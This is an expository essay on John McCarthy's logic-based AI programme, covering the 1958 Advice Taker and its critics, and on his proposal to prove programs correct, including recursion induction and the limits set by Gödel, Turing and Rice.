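# John McCarthy's logic-based programme for artificial intelligence, and formal rigour as a route to safe machines

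## Two uses of logic: describing the world to a machine, and proving things about a machine

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name and helped to found the field. For most of his career he argued for two proposals based on mathematical logic. One was that a machine should store what it knows as sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by drawing conclusions from them. The other was that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of testing them on examples. The first concerns how a machine should reason, and the second how programmers can establish that a program is correct, but the two are easy to confuse because McCarthy made both at about the same time and with much the same mathematics.

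### From mathematics to logic

McCarthy trained as a pure mathematician. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, traces McCarthy's interest in thinking machines to a symposium on the brain that he attended at Caltech in September 1948. A year later McCarthy went to Princeton, where he wrote a doctoral thesis on differential equations. His first idea was to model a brain and its environment as two finite automata (abstract machines with a finite number of internal states) that acted on each other. The mathematician John von Neumann encouraged him to write it up. But McCarthy was concerned that even if the brain automaton came to act intelligently, its inner workings would not explicitly represent what it knew. He thought that people do represent knowledge explicitly, and he wanted computers to do the same.

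In August 1955 McCarthy, by then at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer workshop on what he called "artificial intelligence". His co-authors were Marvin Minsky, a young mathematician at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe every part of intelligence, including learning, exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. The conjecture assumes that someone can write the description down, but not that it must be written in logic. The proposal's topics also include networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creative thought.

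McCarthy moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and in 1958 began work on Lisp, which became the standard programming language of AI research. A Lisp program is a collection of mathematical functions, often defined in terms of themselves, that operate on symbolic expressions, including other Lisp programs. Lisp suited both of his proposals because a sentence of logic is a symbolic expression and one can prove theorems about functions. He went to Stanford in 1962. According to the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy*, he became founding director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1965, and he ran it until 1980.

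### What a deduction guarantees

The logic in question is mostly predicate logic, a formal language for talking about objects, their properties and the relations between them. It has symbols for "and", "not" and "if … then", and for "every" and "some". An axiom is a sentence that one takes as a starting point. A deduction is a series of steps from the axioms to a conclusion, where a fixed rule licenses each step. A short example:

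1. For every x, if x is a closed valve, then no water passes through x.
2. Valve 3 is a closed valve.
3. Therefore, no water passes through valve 3.

In symbols, the first line is ∀x (Closed(x) → ¬Flows(x)). The rule that yields line 3 depends only on the form of lines 1 and 2. It would work just as well if "closed valve" meant "prime number", so a machine can apply it without a definition of "valve".

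Good rules are what logicians call sound, which means that "no deduction takes one from true premises to a false conclusion", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* puts it. Philosophers also apply the word to single arguments, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* counts an argument as sound only if its premises are also true. If somebody wrote down line 2 after reading a faulty gauge, water could be running through valve 3 even though the rules are sound and the deduction follows them correctly. The argument would then be unsound because line 2 is false.

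In McCarthy's first proposal, the machine itself makes deductions of this kind. In *A Lot of Concepts*, a glossary of the ideas he thought human-level AI would need, he described an agent that represents its world, its goals and its current situation as logical sentences and infers which action is appropriate. A robot that stores the three lines above, and whose goal is to get water into a tank behind valve 3, can conclude that it should open the valve. If the valve sticks in cold weather, the robot's owner can add a sentence saying so without changing the program. The Advice Taker, a program McCarthy proposed in 1958, was meant to work this way. Nilsson quotes McCarthy's reason for preferring sentences to special-purpose code: "Sentences can be true in much wider contexts than specific programs can be useful."

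### Specification, testing and proof

In the second proposal, the deduction is about the program itself. This requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Take a program that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. It could be written as "if a < b, return b; otherwise return a". Its specification has two clauses. The result must be at least as large as both a and b, and it must equal one of them. Both clauses are necessary. Without the second, a program that always returns the largest number the machine can hold would satisfy the specification.

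Programmers normally check this by testing. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a 1962 paper that he retyped in 1996, McCarthy (1996) described debugging as "the testing of a program on cases one hopes are typical", carried on until the program seems to work, and added that this hope is often vain. Testing every case would take too long. If a and b are 64-bit numbers, the usual size on a modern computer, each has 2^64 possible values, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion pairs every second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all.

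This kind of calculation goes back to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he considered a multiplier for 27-bit numbers in a computer at his university. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would now take about seven months. But every bit added to both numbers multiplies the work by four, so testing every input to a 64-bit multiplier is still infeasible. Testing only a sample is not enough either, because it may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that anyone who wants to be convinced that a program or device is correct has to reason about its internal structure.

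The proof for the one-line program has two cases. If a < b, the program returns b, which is larger than a, equal to b, and one of the two inputs. Otherwise, it returns a, which is at least as large as b, equal to a, and also one of the two inputs. These cases cover all 2^128 input pairs because the argument doesn't depend on particular values of a and b. The proof assumes that the comparison a < b gives the right result and that the machine executes the program as written, so it can't rule out an error in the multiplier or the comparison circuit.

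Proofs about longer programs are long, dull and easy to get wrong, so McCarthy wanted a machine to check them. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. It can be simple because it does not have to find the proof. McCarthy also expected checkers to make proofs easier to write, because a checker can do far more calculation at each step than a human reader will tolerate, which allows bigger steps.

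McCarthy held this view for decades. *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (draft, October 1985) likens debugging to checking a theorem by substituting numbers into it, and calls the practice "a mathematical disgrace". Programmers would still make errors under his scheme, and one whose proof failed would have to repair the proof, and perhaps the program too, and then try again. But he believed this process could come to an end, whereas no feasible number of successful runs could show that a program was correct, except in a few unimportant cases.

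### What Gödel, Turing and Rice rule out

Three theorems rule out a single method that settles every question about every program, but they do not prevent a proof about a particular program, such as the two-step proof above. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms can be listed by a mechanical procedure, leaves some true statements without a proof. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. His theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. To see why Rice's theorem holds, suppose a method could tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a forbidden word. Take any program Q, and write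 a new program that runs Q with its output discarded and then prints the word. The new program prints the word exactly when Q stops, so the method would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

McCarthy knew the results of Gödel and Turing and discussed them in the 1962 paper. He classed the search for an infallible detector of endless loops among "Quixotic enterprises". He also thought that the statements without proofs "tend to be of a rather sweeping character", such as the consistency of the whole system, and he hoped for a theory good enough for practical jobs like showing that a compiler correctly translates a programming language into machine instructions. A real computer has finite memory, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle one could detect an endless loop by watching for a repeated state. McCarthy did not care for this solution, writing that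 anyone who waits for an IBM 7090 to repeat a state "is in for a very long wait".

Dijkstra avoided the problem by restricting the programs he considered. In *On the reliability of programs* he proposed looking for the subclass of "intellectually manageable programs", whose structure lets a person justify believing in them without excessive reasoning. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no method can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a given standard of alignment (roughly, of doing what people want). They conclude that the guarantee should come from the model's architecture rather than from inspecting the model afterwards.

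Others are more pessimistic. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can verify a single fixed system, but argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. This follows from Rice's theorem. A system could still adopt only those changes that come with a checked proof. Gumbau Mezquita replies that all such schemes sacrifice generality, speed or exactness for the guarantee, which may be true but does not make them impossible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment can be solved at all, but reads the theorems more narrowly, as worst-case results that limit the prospect of a general certifying procedure without making every restricted system hard to verify.

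### Why the first project does not deliver the second

McCarthy and his colleagues pursued both projects at once. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT progress report from about the beginning of 1960, McCarthy and Minsky put them under separate headings. Members of the group had begun programming a version of the Advice Taker, while McCarthy hoped that machine-checked proofs would eventually "eliminate debugging". The report drew a modest connection between the two, saying that a better understanding of computation would help people who wanted machines to improve their own programs and who were spending most of their effort "fighting the language". Nilsson's memoir likewise treats the work on proofs as a complement to the work on AI.

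A machine can reason in logic without anyone having proved anything about it. The robot with the faulty gauge floods the basement even though its reasoning is sound. The program that carries out its deductions may also have bugs, and writing the robot's knowledge in logic doesn't remove them. A machine that accepts new facts is, if anything, harder to prove things about, because the proof has to cover whatever people may tell it later. Conversely, a program can be proved correct without containing any description of the world, as a sorting routine can.

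The two uses of logic meet in programs meant to achieve something in the physical world. *Mathematical Theory of Computation and Program Verification*, a draft research proposal of March 1975 in McCarthy's files, separates these from programs that can be specified by a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs. Whether a stock-control system is correct, for instance, depends on how the stored objects and the people in the warehouse behave. To prove anything about such a program, one must first write down one's assumptions about the world, and the draft points out that a program that decides what to do by reasoning about the world needs a language for the same thing. Proofs about programs that do more than pure calculation therefore need the descriptions of the world that McCarthy's work on artificial intelligence was trying to supply.

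The argument for rigour as a route to safety is that exact statement and proof make a machine less likely to do harm. If a machine stores its knowledge as sentences, people can in principle read those sentences and correct any that are false. If a program has been proved correct, certain failures cannot happen as long as the premises of the proof hold. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so a program can be proved correct and still do harm if the specification requires something harmful.

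McCarthy rarely wrote in terms of safety. He did write that if a program is to be kept from unethical actions, "its designers will have to build in an attitude about that", but Nilsson quotes this among remarks on philosophy, not in connection with proofs. When McCarthy wrote about proofs, he usually said "correct" and "meets its specifications"; Dijkstra more often talked about reliability. McCarthy did use the word "safely" in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft from September of that year, where he imagines a program that directs landings at an airport and requires that "the airplanes land safely". He added that whether the program meets that requirement is a mathematical question only for someone who has a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes.

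## 1958 to 1960: a program that could be told facts

McCarthy presented the Advice Taker in November 1958 at a symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes" at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. The laboratory's *Proceedings* (1959) give the dates as 24 to 27 November and place his paper third, after those of Minsky and the physicist Donald MacKay. A copy in McCarthy's Stanford files is wrongly dated December 1959. Time's *Machines with Experience*, a news report on the meeting, described its purpose as lifting computers "above the rank of half-witted prodigies".

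*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes the Advice Taker, a program that nobody had yet written. McCarthy planned to build it with Minsky, but added that Minsky was not responsible for the views in the paper. In *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (McCarthy, 1960), he explained that his group had designed Lisp for experiments with the Advice Taker.

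### Why facts instead of commands

McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do. The programs of the time learned only in ways that their programmers had foreseen. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted the weight it gave to features of a position and varied its play when it reached a position from which it had lost before. McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed scheme could discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition, a strategic idea about which player can force the other to give way.

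In theory, a machine could learn any behaviour by generating behaviours and trying them out, whether it represented them as "nerve nets" (networks of simplified neurons), Turing machines or computer programs. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possible ones and, more importantly, that a small change in an idea usually requires more than a small change in the wiring or code. He compared this to a human genetic code made of blueprints, where a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet.

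There was some evidence for this. R. M. Friedberg of IBM had tried to make a machine learn by changing its program at random and testing the result. McCarthy (1986) recalled in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that the method learned only how to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. Herbert Simon showed that it did worse than testing each program thoroughly and discarding any that wasn't perfect. This counts against random changes to machine code, but much less against neural networks, which have since learned a great deal through small numerical adjustments that are not random. McCarthy's separate point about instruction holds up better, because someone who wants one particular change in a network's behaviour can't simply look up which numbers to alter.

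McCarthy proposed using language instead. He argued that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". The early versions of the Advice Taker would only be told things, and learning from experience would come later.

People can tell a machine things in two ways. An imperative sentence gives an order, and a declarative sentence states a fact. Programmers instruct computers mostly with imperatives, whereas people instruct each other mostly with declaratives, plus a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy granted that imperatives have advantages. A machine carries out a ready-made procedure faster, and the procedure works even if the machine knows nothing beforehand. For declaratives he listed four:

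- The machine can combine a new fact with what it already knows.
- Facts have logical consequences, so the machine can have more available than anyone told it.
- The meaning of facts depends much less on their order, which makes it easier to add an afterthought.
- Their effect depends less on the machine's previous state, so the instructor needs to know less about that state.

In 1986, McCarthy gave the example that two objects make a noise when they collide. A machine with this fact can use it to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain a silence. For example, if a driver hears brakes squeal but no crash, the cars probably didn't collide. The command "to make a noise, bang two objects together" covers only making a noise.

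### How the program would run

The Advice Taker would store all its expressions as lists. Some would be declarative sentences, and others would name individuals, functions or programs. Certain expressions would count as "objects", meaning that there was something to say about them that one could not work out from their form. McCarthy wrote that the number 1776 is an object to most Americans because they associate it with the American Revolution, while 3812 is just a number. Each object would have a "property list" containing the things worth saying about it.

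The "immediate deduction routine" would take a list of premises and write down everything that follows from them in one step. McCarthy expected it to need only one rule, which combines substitution with modus ponens. Substitution puts a particular name, such as "desk", in place of a variable. Modus ponens goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The routine would contain no hints about the subject under discussion, such as airports or checkers.

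Some of the conclusions would be imperatives, and the program would obey them. An imperative might make it print a sentence, move sentences from one list to another, or run the deduction routine again on a new list. By deducing and obeying in a cycle, the program could direct its own reasoning. This was the main difference from earlier programs such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw. That program proved theorems of logic, but its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, were written into its code. McCarthy wanted his program's heuristics to be sentences too, so that a person could improve its search by telling it something.

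### From the desk to the car

McCarthy's example is about a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is at home as well. The solution is to walk to the car and then drive, and the Advice Taker has to deduce this from 16 premises:

- Five premises give locations: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county).
- Two more make "at" transitive, which means that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
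- walkable(home) and drivable(county) say where one can walk and where one can drive.
- If walkable(x), at(y, x) and at(z, x), and if at(I, y), then can(go(y, z, walking)). That is, if one can walk around in x, if y and z are both in x, and if I am at y, then I can walk from y to z.
- If drivable(x), at(y, x) and at(z, x), and if at(car, y) and at(I, car), then can(go(y, z, driving)). This is the same rule for driving, with the added conditions that the car is at y and I am at the car.
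- did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y). Once I have gone from x to y by means z, I am at y.
- want(at(I, airport)) states the goal.
- Three general rules deal with plans. They use the expression canachult(x, y, z), apparently short for "can achieve ultimately", which means that in a situation where x holds, one can do y and so eventually bring about z.

The first rule about plans is that if x makes y possible, and doing y leads to z, then canachult(x, y, z). The second joins two such steps into a plan, prog(y, u), meaning "do y and then u". The third leads to action: x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y). This means that if x holds now, a plan starting from x would bring about w, and w is wanted, then do the first part of the plan.

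The deduction takes eight steps:

1. at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking)). This is the rule for walking, with "home" for x, "desk" for y and "car" for z.
2. at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving)). This is the rule for driving, with "county" for x.
3. did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car). After the walk, I am at the car.
4. did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport). After the drive, I am at the airport.
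5. canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car)). This follows from steps 1 and 3.
6. canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport)). This follows from steps 2 and 4.
7. canachult(at(I, desk), prog(W, D), at(I, airport)). Here W is short for the walk in step 5 and D for the drive in step 6. Together they make a plan that leads from the desk to the airport.
8. do(go(desk, car, walking)). I am at the desk, the plan leads to the airport, and I want to be there, so walk to the car.

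The last line is an imperative, and the program carries it out. McCarthy later wrote in *Circumscription* that the act creates a new situation and the program then decides again what to do. The 1958 paper doesn't work out this second round. Only the drive remains by then, but the rule that leads to action needs a plan with two parts. McCarthy noted that he still had to find a way to treat a single action as a one-step plan.

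The formulas also leave out time. Step 2 uses the premise at(car, home), and the plan works only if the car is still at home after the walk. Any person would assume this, but it is not among the premises. McCarthy's *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (1963) gave the Advice Taker a theory of situations and of how actions change them. This led to the frame problem, the problem of stating briefly what an action leaves unchanged.

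### Choosing the premises

McCarthy wrote that "the intelligence, if any, of the advice taker" would lie in the procedures that choose the premises, not in the deduction routine. Akman (1995) also stresses this in *V. Lifschitz, ed., Formalizing Common Sense*, a review of McCarthy's collected papers on the subject. In the example, once somebody has picked out the right 16 sentences, the eight steps are almost mechanical. The hard part is finding those 16 among everything in the machine's memory. McCarthy ruled out running the deduction routine on the whole memory because it would take too long.

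He did sketch a procedure, which starts with only the goal, want(at(I, airport)), on the program's main list. An observation routine identifies the type of sentence. The program then deduces what to do from this observation and a short list of "standing orders", which people would change only when they made major changes to the program. First it looks for a property list under the exact goal. If it has never had to get to the airport before, it probably finds nothing, so it tries the more general heading want(at(I, x)). The information there about getting to places includes the rules for walking and driving, and an instruction to observe where "I" am, which supplies at(I, desk). The three rules about plans are under the still more general heading want(x). The program also works upwards from the origin and the destination to find a place that contains both. This leads it to the rule for driving,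 which requires being at the car, and repeating the search leads it to the rule for walking.

McCarthy insisted that the program's memory not be prepared specially for this problem. Apart from the goal and the current location, every premise had to be something that any machine that could find its way as well as a person would already know. Otherwise the program wouldn't have common sense, which he defined as automatically deducing "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

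But McCarthy had not worked out the standing orders, and he left the full account of the heuristics to another paper, so he had specified least the part of the Advice Taker where he located its intelligence.

### Easier to instruct, harder to predict

The 1958 paper is mainly about learning and does not discuss danger. In an early progress report from their group at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky presented the Advice Taker as a way of communicating with a computer more effectively. Still, the advantages McCarthy claimed for declarative sentences include a kind of control over the machine, because a person could correct it without knowing how it worked inside, much as one corrects a colleague. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1990), he called the usual method, modifying a program or its database directly, "education by brain surgery".

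A machine that is easy to instruct can still be hard to predict. Someone who adds a sentence without knowing what sentences the machine already holds can't foresee everything that will follow from it. The person who supplies the fact about colliding objects doesn't decide whether the machine will use it to make a noise or to avoid one. McCarthy thought this was a strength, since it lets one fact serve many purposes. But he also observed in 1990 that programmers who wanted to anticipate a program's deductions did so by restricting its language. The programming language Prolog, for instance, relies on sentences of roughly the form "if A and B, then C". Many other programs used restricted forms of inference to run fast and to draw only the kinds of conclusion their designers expected. He believed the need for such specialised inference would be temporary. In 1958 he had wanted everything except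 the most routine behaviour to be open to improvement, including the mechanism that did the improving.

Telling the machine things is also a limited way to correct it, because in ordinary logic a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Suppose a flood closes the road to the airport. Telling the Advice Taker about the flood would not stop it from deducing that one can drive there, because drivable(county) and the rule for driving would still be in its memory. Somebody would have to delete or rewrite one of those sentences, and would first need to know it was there. McCarthy later worked on rules that allow for exceptions, largely because of difficulties like this one. His 1958 argument for declarative sentences gave good reason to think that people could teach such a machine easily, weaker reason to think that they could correct it, and hardly any to think that they could predict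 it.

### Bar-Hillel and Selfridge

The first response came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician known for work on machine translation. In the printed *Discussion of the Paper*, he said McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. He thought the first part of the paper was full of unclear philosophical assumptions, but for lack of time he discussed only the airport example.

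Bar-Hillel first objected to McCarthy's use of the word "at". In "I am at the desk" and "the desk is at home", "at" seems to mean something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of". That relation isn't transitive, because if it were, everything would be in the immediate neighbourhood of everything else. A machine might still reach a right conclusion from a false premise, as people often do, but Bar-Hillel thought it bad advice to let a machine do so consistently. McCarthy replied that he had not been trying to capture the meaning of the English word, and that "at" was only a label for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, which is transitive. The objection hardly affects the example in any case, because none of the eight steps uses the transitivity of "at".

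It does point to a more general difficulty. Somebody can challenge almost any formal rule by asking exactly what its words mean. McCarthy was still answering this challenge in 1986, when he imagined a critic haggling over the word "on" in "The book is on the table" by asking what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before one can use the word. He called these "Socratic puzzles" and complained that they lead to examples that never arise in life. But he also accepted that no axiom is free of context, and proposed making the context an explicit part of the logic.

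Bar-Hillel asked his "major question" about McCarthy's claim that the premises would already be in memory. He said that if this meant only that a machine must know what a human knows to behave like one, it was not very important. McCarthy answered that he had meant to exclude a kind of cheating. He could have given the machine the sentence "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", but a machine that stored such a sentence for every pair of n places would need n(n − 1)/2 of them. For 1,000 places that is 499,500 sentences, which nobody memorizes.

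The objection about relevance was more serious. Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in its memory would pick out the few it needed. He pointed out that people often fail at this themselves, and he did not believe that any program could separate the facts relevant to a given problem from all the others in the universe. He put the task at 10^10 orders of magnitude harder than finding heuristics for simple logical proofs, though he can hardly have meant the figure literally. McCarthy's reply doesn't address this objection, even though it concerns the part of the program that he had said would contain its intelligence.

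Bar-Hillel also denied that "walk to your car" follows from the premises "in any serious sense". He objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the man might decide to cancel his flight, and that the answer surely depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car. But the conclusion does follow, because under the last premise the machine should begin any plan that leads to something wanted. Bar-Hillel's objections are instead reasons to reject that premise. If the machine also knew a two-step plan for getting there by taxi, the same rule would require it to begin that plan as well, and the 16 premises provide no way to choose between the two.

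Bar-Hillel said that making the argument sound would require increasing its complexity by many orders of magnitude. McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he maintained that the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make the rest easy to add. He was probably right that the difficulties were already present, since time, exceptions and relevance all cause trouble in the airport example. But adding the rest did not prove easy, and Bar-Hillel was right about how much work remained. McCarthy and Minsky's group started on a version of the program, and Minsky and Steve Russell programmed routines for pursuing goals and subgoals. According to McCarthy, the main attempt in the years that followed was the 1964 Harvard thesis of Fischer Black, later famous for a formula for pricing stock options. McCarthy did not try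 to build the program himself because he first wanted to learn how to express common-sense knowledge in logic. He was still trying in 1986, and in 1990 he wrote that the plan was "still far from being immediately realizable".

Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher in pattern recognition, thought that McCarthy and Bar-Hillel both trusted deduction too much, although Bar-Hillel wanted better deductions. Selfridge claimed never to have heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises. He thought McCarthy was wrong to take deductive logic as a ready-made source of infallible results, because people had to work it out like everything else. He cared less about whether the program was logically consistent than about whether McCarthy could find the small changes that would make it work. Bar-Hillel objected that this was beside the point if the Advice Taker was supposed to reach its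 conclusions by faultless deduction. Selfridge answered that he was defending only McCarthy, not the program.

McCarthy also responded to the complaint about his philosophical assumptions. He admitted making some, and said that anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds in a theory of knowledge. He hoped such theories would one day be a branch of applied mathematics "no more mysterious or controversial than physics". According to Akman, the 1963 memo on situations and actions was an answer to this part of Bar-Hillel's criticism.

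### "Its premises cannot be guaranteed"

McCarthy replied to the argument between Bar-Hillel and Selfridge that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed". He added that the program was meant to conclude do(go(desk, car, walking)), meaning that it should walk from the desk to the car, and not at(I, airport), meaning that it was at the airport.

This concession limits what anyone can say about the safety of a machine that reasons this way, because one false premise is enough to cause trouble, as with the faulty gauge on the valve. If a neighbour has borrowed the car, all eight steps still follow from the premises, but the man will not find the car in the driveway.

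Someone can read through the 16 premises, find the false one and replace it, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Catching it earlier would require a way to check the premises against the world, which the logic doesn't provide.

Even true premises would not make the machine safe. Soundness concerns truth, and "walk to the car" is an order, which is neither true nor false. Whether it is a good order depends on the premise that turns plans into actions, and that premise does not account for a plan's other effects. If the only plan the machine could find for reaching the airport went through a neighbour's fence, it would order the first step of that plan. To call the machine safe, one would have to show that its facts are true, that no relevant facts are missing, and that people should accept its rule for issuing orders.

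## 1961 to 1973: proofs in place of debugging

The Advice Taker's premises were about desks, cars and roads, and its logic could not guarantee that they were true. Premises about a computer program are easier to establish, because people decide what each instruction in a programming language means. Once they have defined those meanings exactly, what a program computes is a mathematical fact. McCarthy had hoped since about 1960 that machine-checked proofs would make debugging unnecessary, and over the next few years he worked out a way to write them.

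He presented the underlying theory at the Western Joint Computer Conference in May 1961. In January 1962 he issued a corrected version as an MIT memo, *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (McCarthy, 1962), which was published in a book the following year. As in 1958, one of his motives was that programs which learn by changing their own behaviour need a way of representing algorithms in which interesting changes are simple.

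In the paper's *Introduction*, McCarthy complained that existing mathematics offered programmers little help. Computability researchers kept proving that more classes of problems had no general solution, and their notations were too clumsy for the algorithms people used. McCarthy wanted a theory of particular programs, with rules for showing that two of them always give the same answers. A programmer could then turn an easily understood program into a faster one without changing its results. He listed more goals than he could meet "in order to encourage a gold rush", and hoped that readers would not be angry about his "meager results".

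McCarthy proposed replacing test cases with proofs in a section he added after the talk, *On the Relations between Computation and Mathematical Logic*. He pointed out that a formal system, by definition, includes a mechanical way to decide whether something is a proof of a given statement. He also thought that a proof could include a request for the machine to search a tree of possibilities, so that the person would not have to write out every case.

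### A proof by recursion induction

McCarthy described programs as functions, using two devices. A conditional expression has the form "if p then a, else b". A recursive definition uses the function in its own definition, but on different inputs. His definition of addition for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on uses both, where m' means the successor of m, the next number up:

m + n = if n = 0 then m, else m' + (n − 1)

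To work out 3 + 2, one moves a unit at a time from the second number to the first: 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 = 5 + 0 = 5.

McCarthy's rule for proving that two functions are equal, which he named recursion induction, starts from an equation that defines a function f recursively. Suppose that computing f from this equation eventually stops for every input in some set. If two functions g and h both satisfy the equation when put in place of f, then they are equal on that set. The rule works because the equation leads from each input in the set to one value in finitely many steps, and any function that satisfies the equation must have that value.

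In the section *Recursion Induction*, he used the rule to prove that (m + n)' = m' + n. In other words, adding 1 to a sum gives the same result as adding 1 to the first number and then adding the second. The proof needs a third function:

f(m, n) = if n = 0 then m', else f(m', n − 1)

Let g(m, n) be (m + n)', the left side of the theorem.

1. By the definition of addition, (m + n)' is the successor of "if n = 0 then m, else m' + (n − 1)".
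2. One can take the successor inside each branch, which gives "if n = 0 then m', else (m' + (n − 1))'".
3. The second branch is g(m', n − 1), so g satisfies the equation for f.

Let h(m, n) be m' + n, the right side.

1. By the definition of addition, with m' in place of m, this is "if n = 0 then m', else (m')' + (n − 1)".
2. The second branch is h(m', n − 1), so h satisfies the equation too.

The computation of f always stops, because n goes down by 1 at each step until it reaches 0. Therefore g and h are equal for all m and n. For example, with m = 3 and n = 2, f(3, 2) = f(4, 1) = f(5, 0) = 6, which equals both (3 + 2)' and 4 + 2.

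The usual proof would use mathematical induction, showing that the theorem holds for n = 0 and that if it holds for one number it holds for the next. McCarthy's version relies instead on the assumption that the computation stops. Without that assumption, his rule would imply that all functions are equal, since every function satisfies the equation f(n) = f(n). The assumption excludes this case because computing f from that equation never stops. McCarthy considered it easy to see that his own f stops, but he admitted that he was "not yet able to discuss formal proofs of convergence". This gap matters because a program can give the right answer whenever it stops and still run forever on some inputs. Computer scientists later used the term "partial correctness" for a proof that leaves this possibility open.

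The theorem also depends on few properties of numbers. McCarthy showed this with a tree in which every point has two branches, one up to the left and one up to the right. In this tree, 0 is the bottom point, m' is the point up and to the left of m, and m − 1 is the point just below m. The definition of addition still makes sense, and (m + n)' = m' + n still holds. But if a is the point up and to the right of 0, the definition gives 0 + a = 0' + 0 = 0', which is the point on the left, so 0 + a is not a. To prove that 0 + m = m, McCarthy had to add assumptions that hold for whole numbers but not for the tree.

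### From functions to loops

Most programmers of the time wrote sequences of commands instead of recursive functions. In his 1962 paper, McCarthy connected the two by treating the values of all a program's variables at a given moment as a single object, the "state vector". Each block of commands is then a function that turns one state vector into another. A later survey, *Program Verification*, credits him with this way of turning a flowchart into a function.

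His example computes the factorial n!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. While n is not 0, the program multiplies s by n and then reduces n by 1. As a function, this is:

g(n, s) = if n = 0 then s, else g(n − 1, n × s)

McCarthy proved that g(n, s) = n! × s. By recursion induction, he only had to check that n! × s satisfies the same equation as g. If n = 0, then n! = 1, so n! × s = s. Otherwise, n! × s = (n − 1)! × (n × s), as the second branch requires. So if s starts at 1, the program ends with n! in s. Starting from n = 3, the pair (n, s) goes from (3, 1) to (2, 3), (1, 6) and (0, 6).

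### Incomplete but adequate

McCarthy had replied to Gödel that an incomplete theory could still be adequate for practical work, and the limits he found in his own rule, recursion induction, were indeed some way beyond what programmers needed. He could get as far as proving that if a prime number divides a × b, it divides a or b. He could state Wilson's theorem, that every prime p divides (p − 1)! + 1, but apparently could not prove it. He also accepted that, because of Gödel's result, no set of rules could prove convergence in every case where it holds.

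He gave a more awkward example in *Proposal for Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation* (McCarthy, 1970), a request to NASA for $33,500 for the first of three years. (The title page is dated July 1970, but the archived copy has a file date of April 1973.) The example is a program that adds four integers, except that it returns 0 if they form a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1970 nobody knew whether the theorem was true, so nobody could prove that the program always added correctly. Testing would not have helped either, because the program would pass every test that didn't use a counterexample. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the program is correct.

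McCarthy thought that real programs are seldom like this. In his view, a programmer has reasons for expecting each step to do the right thing, these reasons are "never deep", and most errors are oversights that the programmer recognises once somebody points them out. The programmer then only has to express the reasons in a form that a machine can check. The whole plan depended on this assumption about how people write programs. It is plausible for ordinary code, although even a shallow argument can be very long when every step is written out. It doesn't apply to a neural network, because no programmer chose its individual numbers for a reason.

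### McCarthy and Painter's compiler

An error in a compiler can make a correct program run incorrectly, because the machine executes the compiler's translation. Compilers were therefore an obvious thing to prove correct. McCarthy and Painter's *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (1967) contains the first published proof of compiler correctness, according to Hutton and Bahr's *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (2017).

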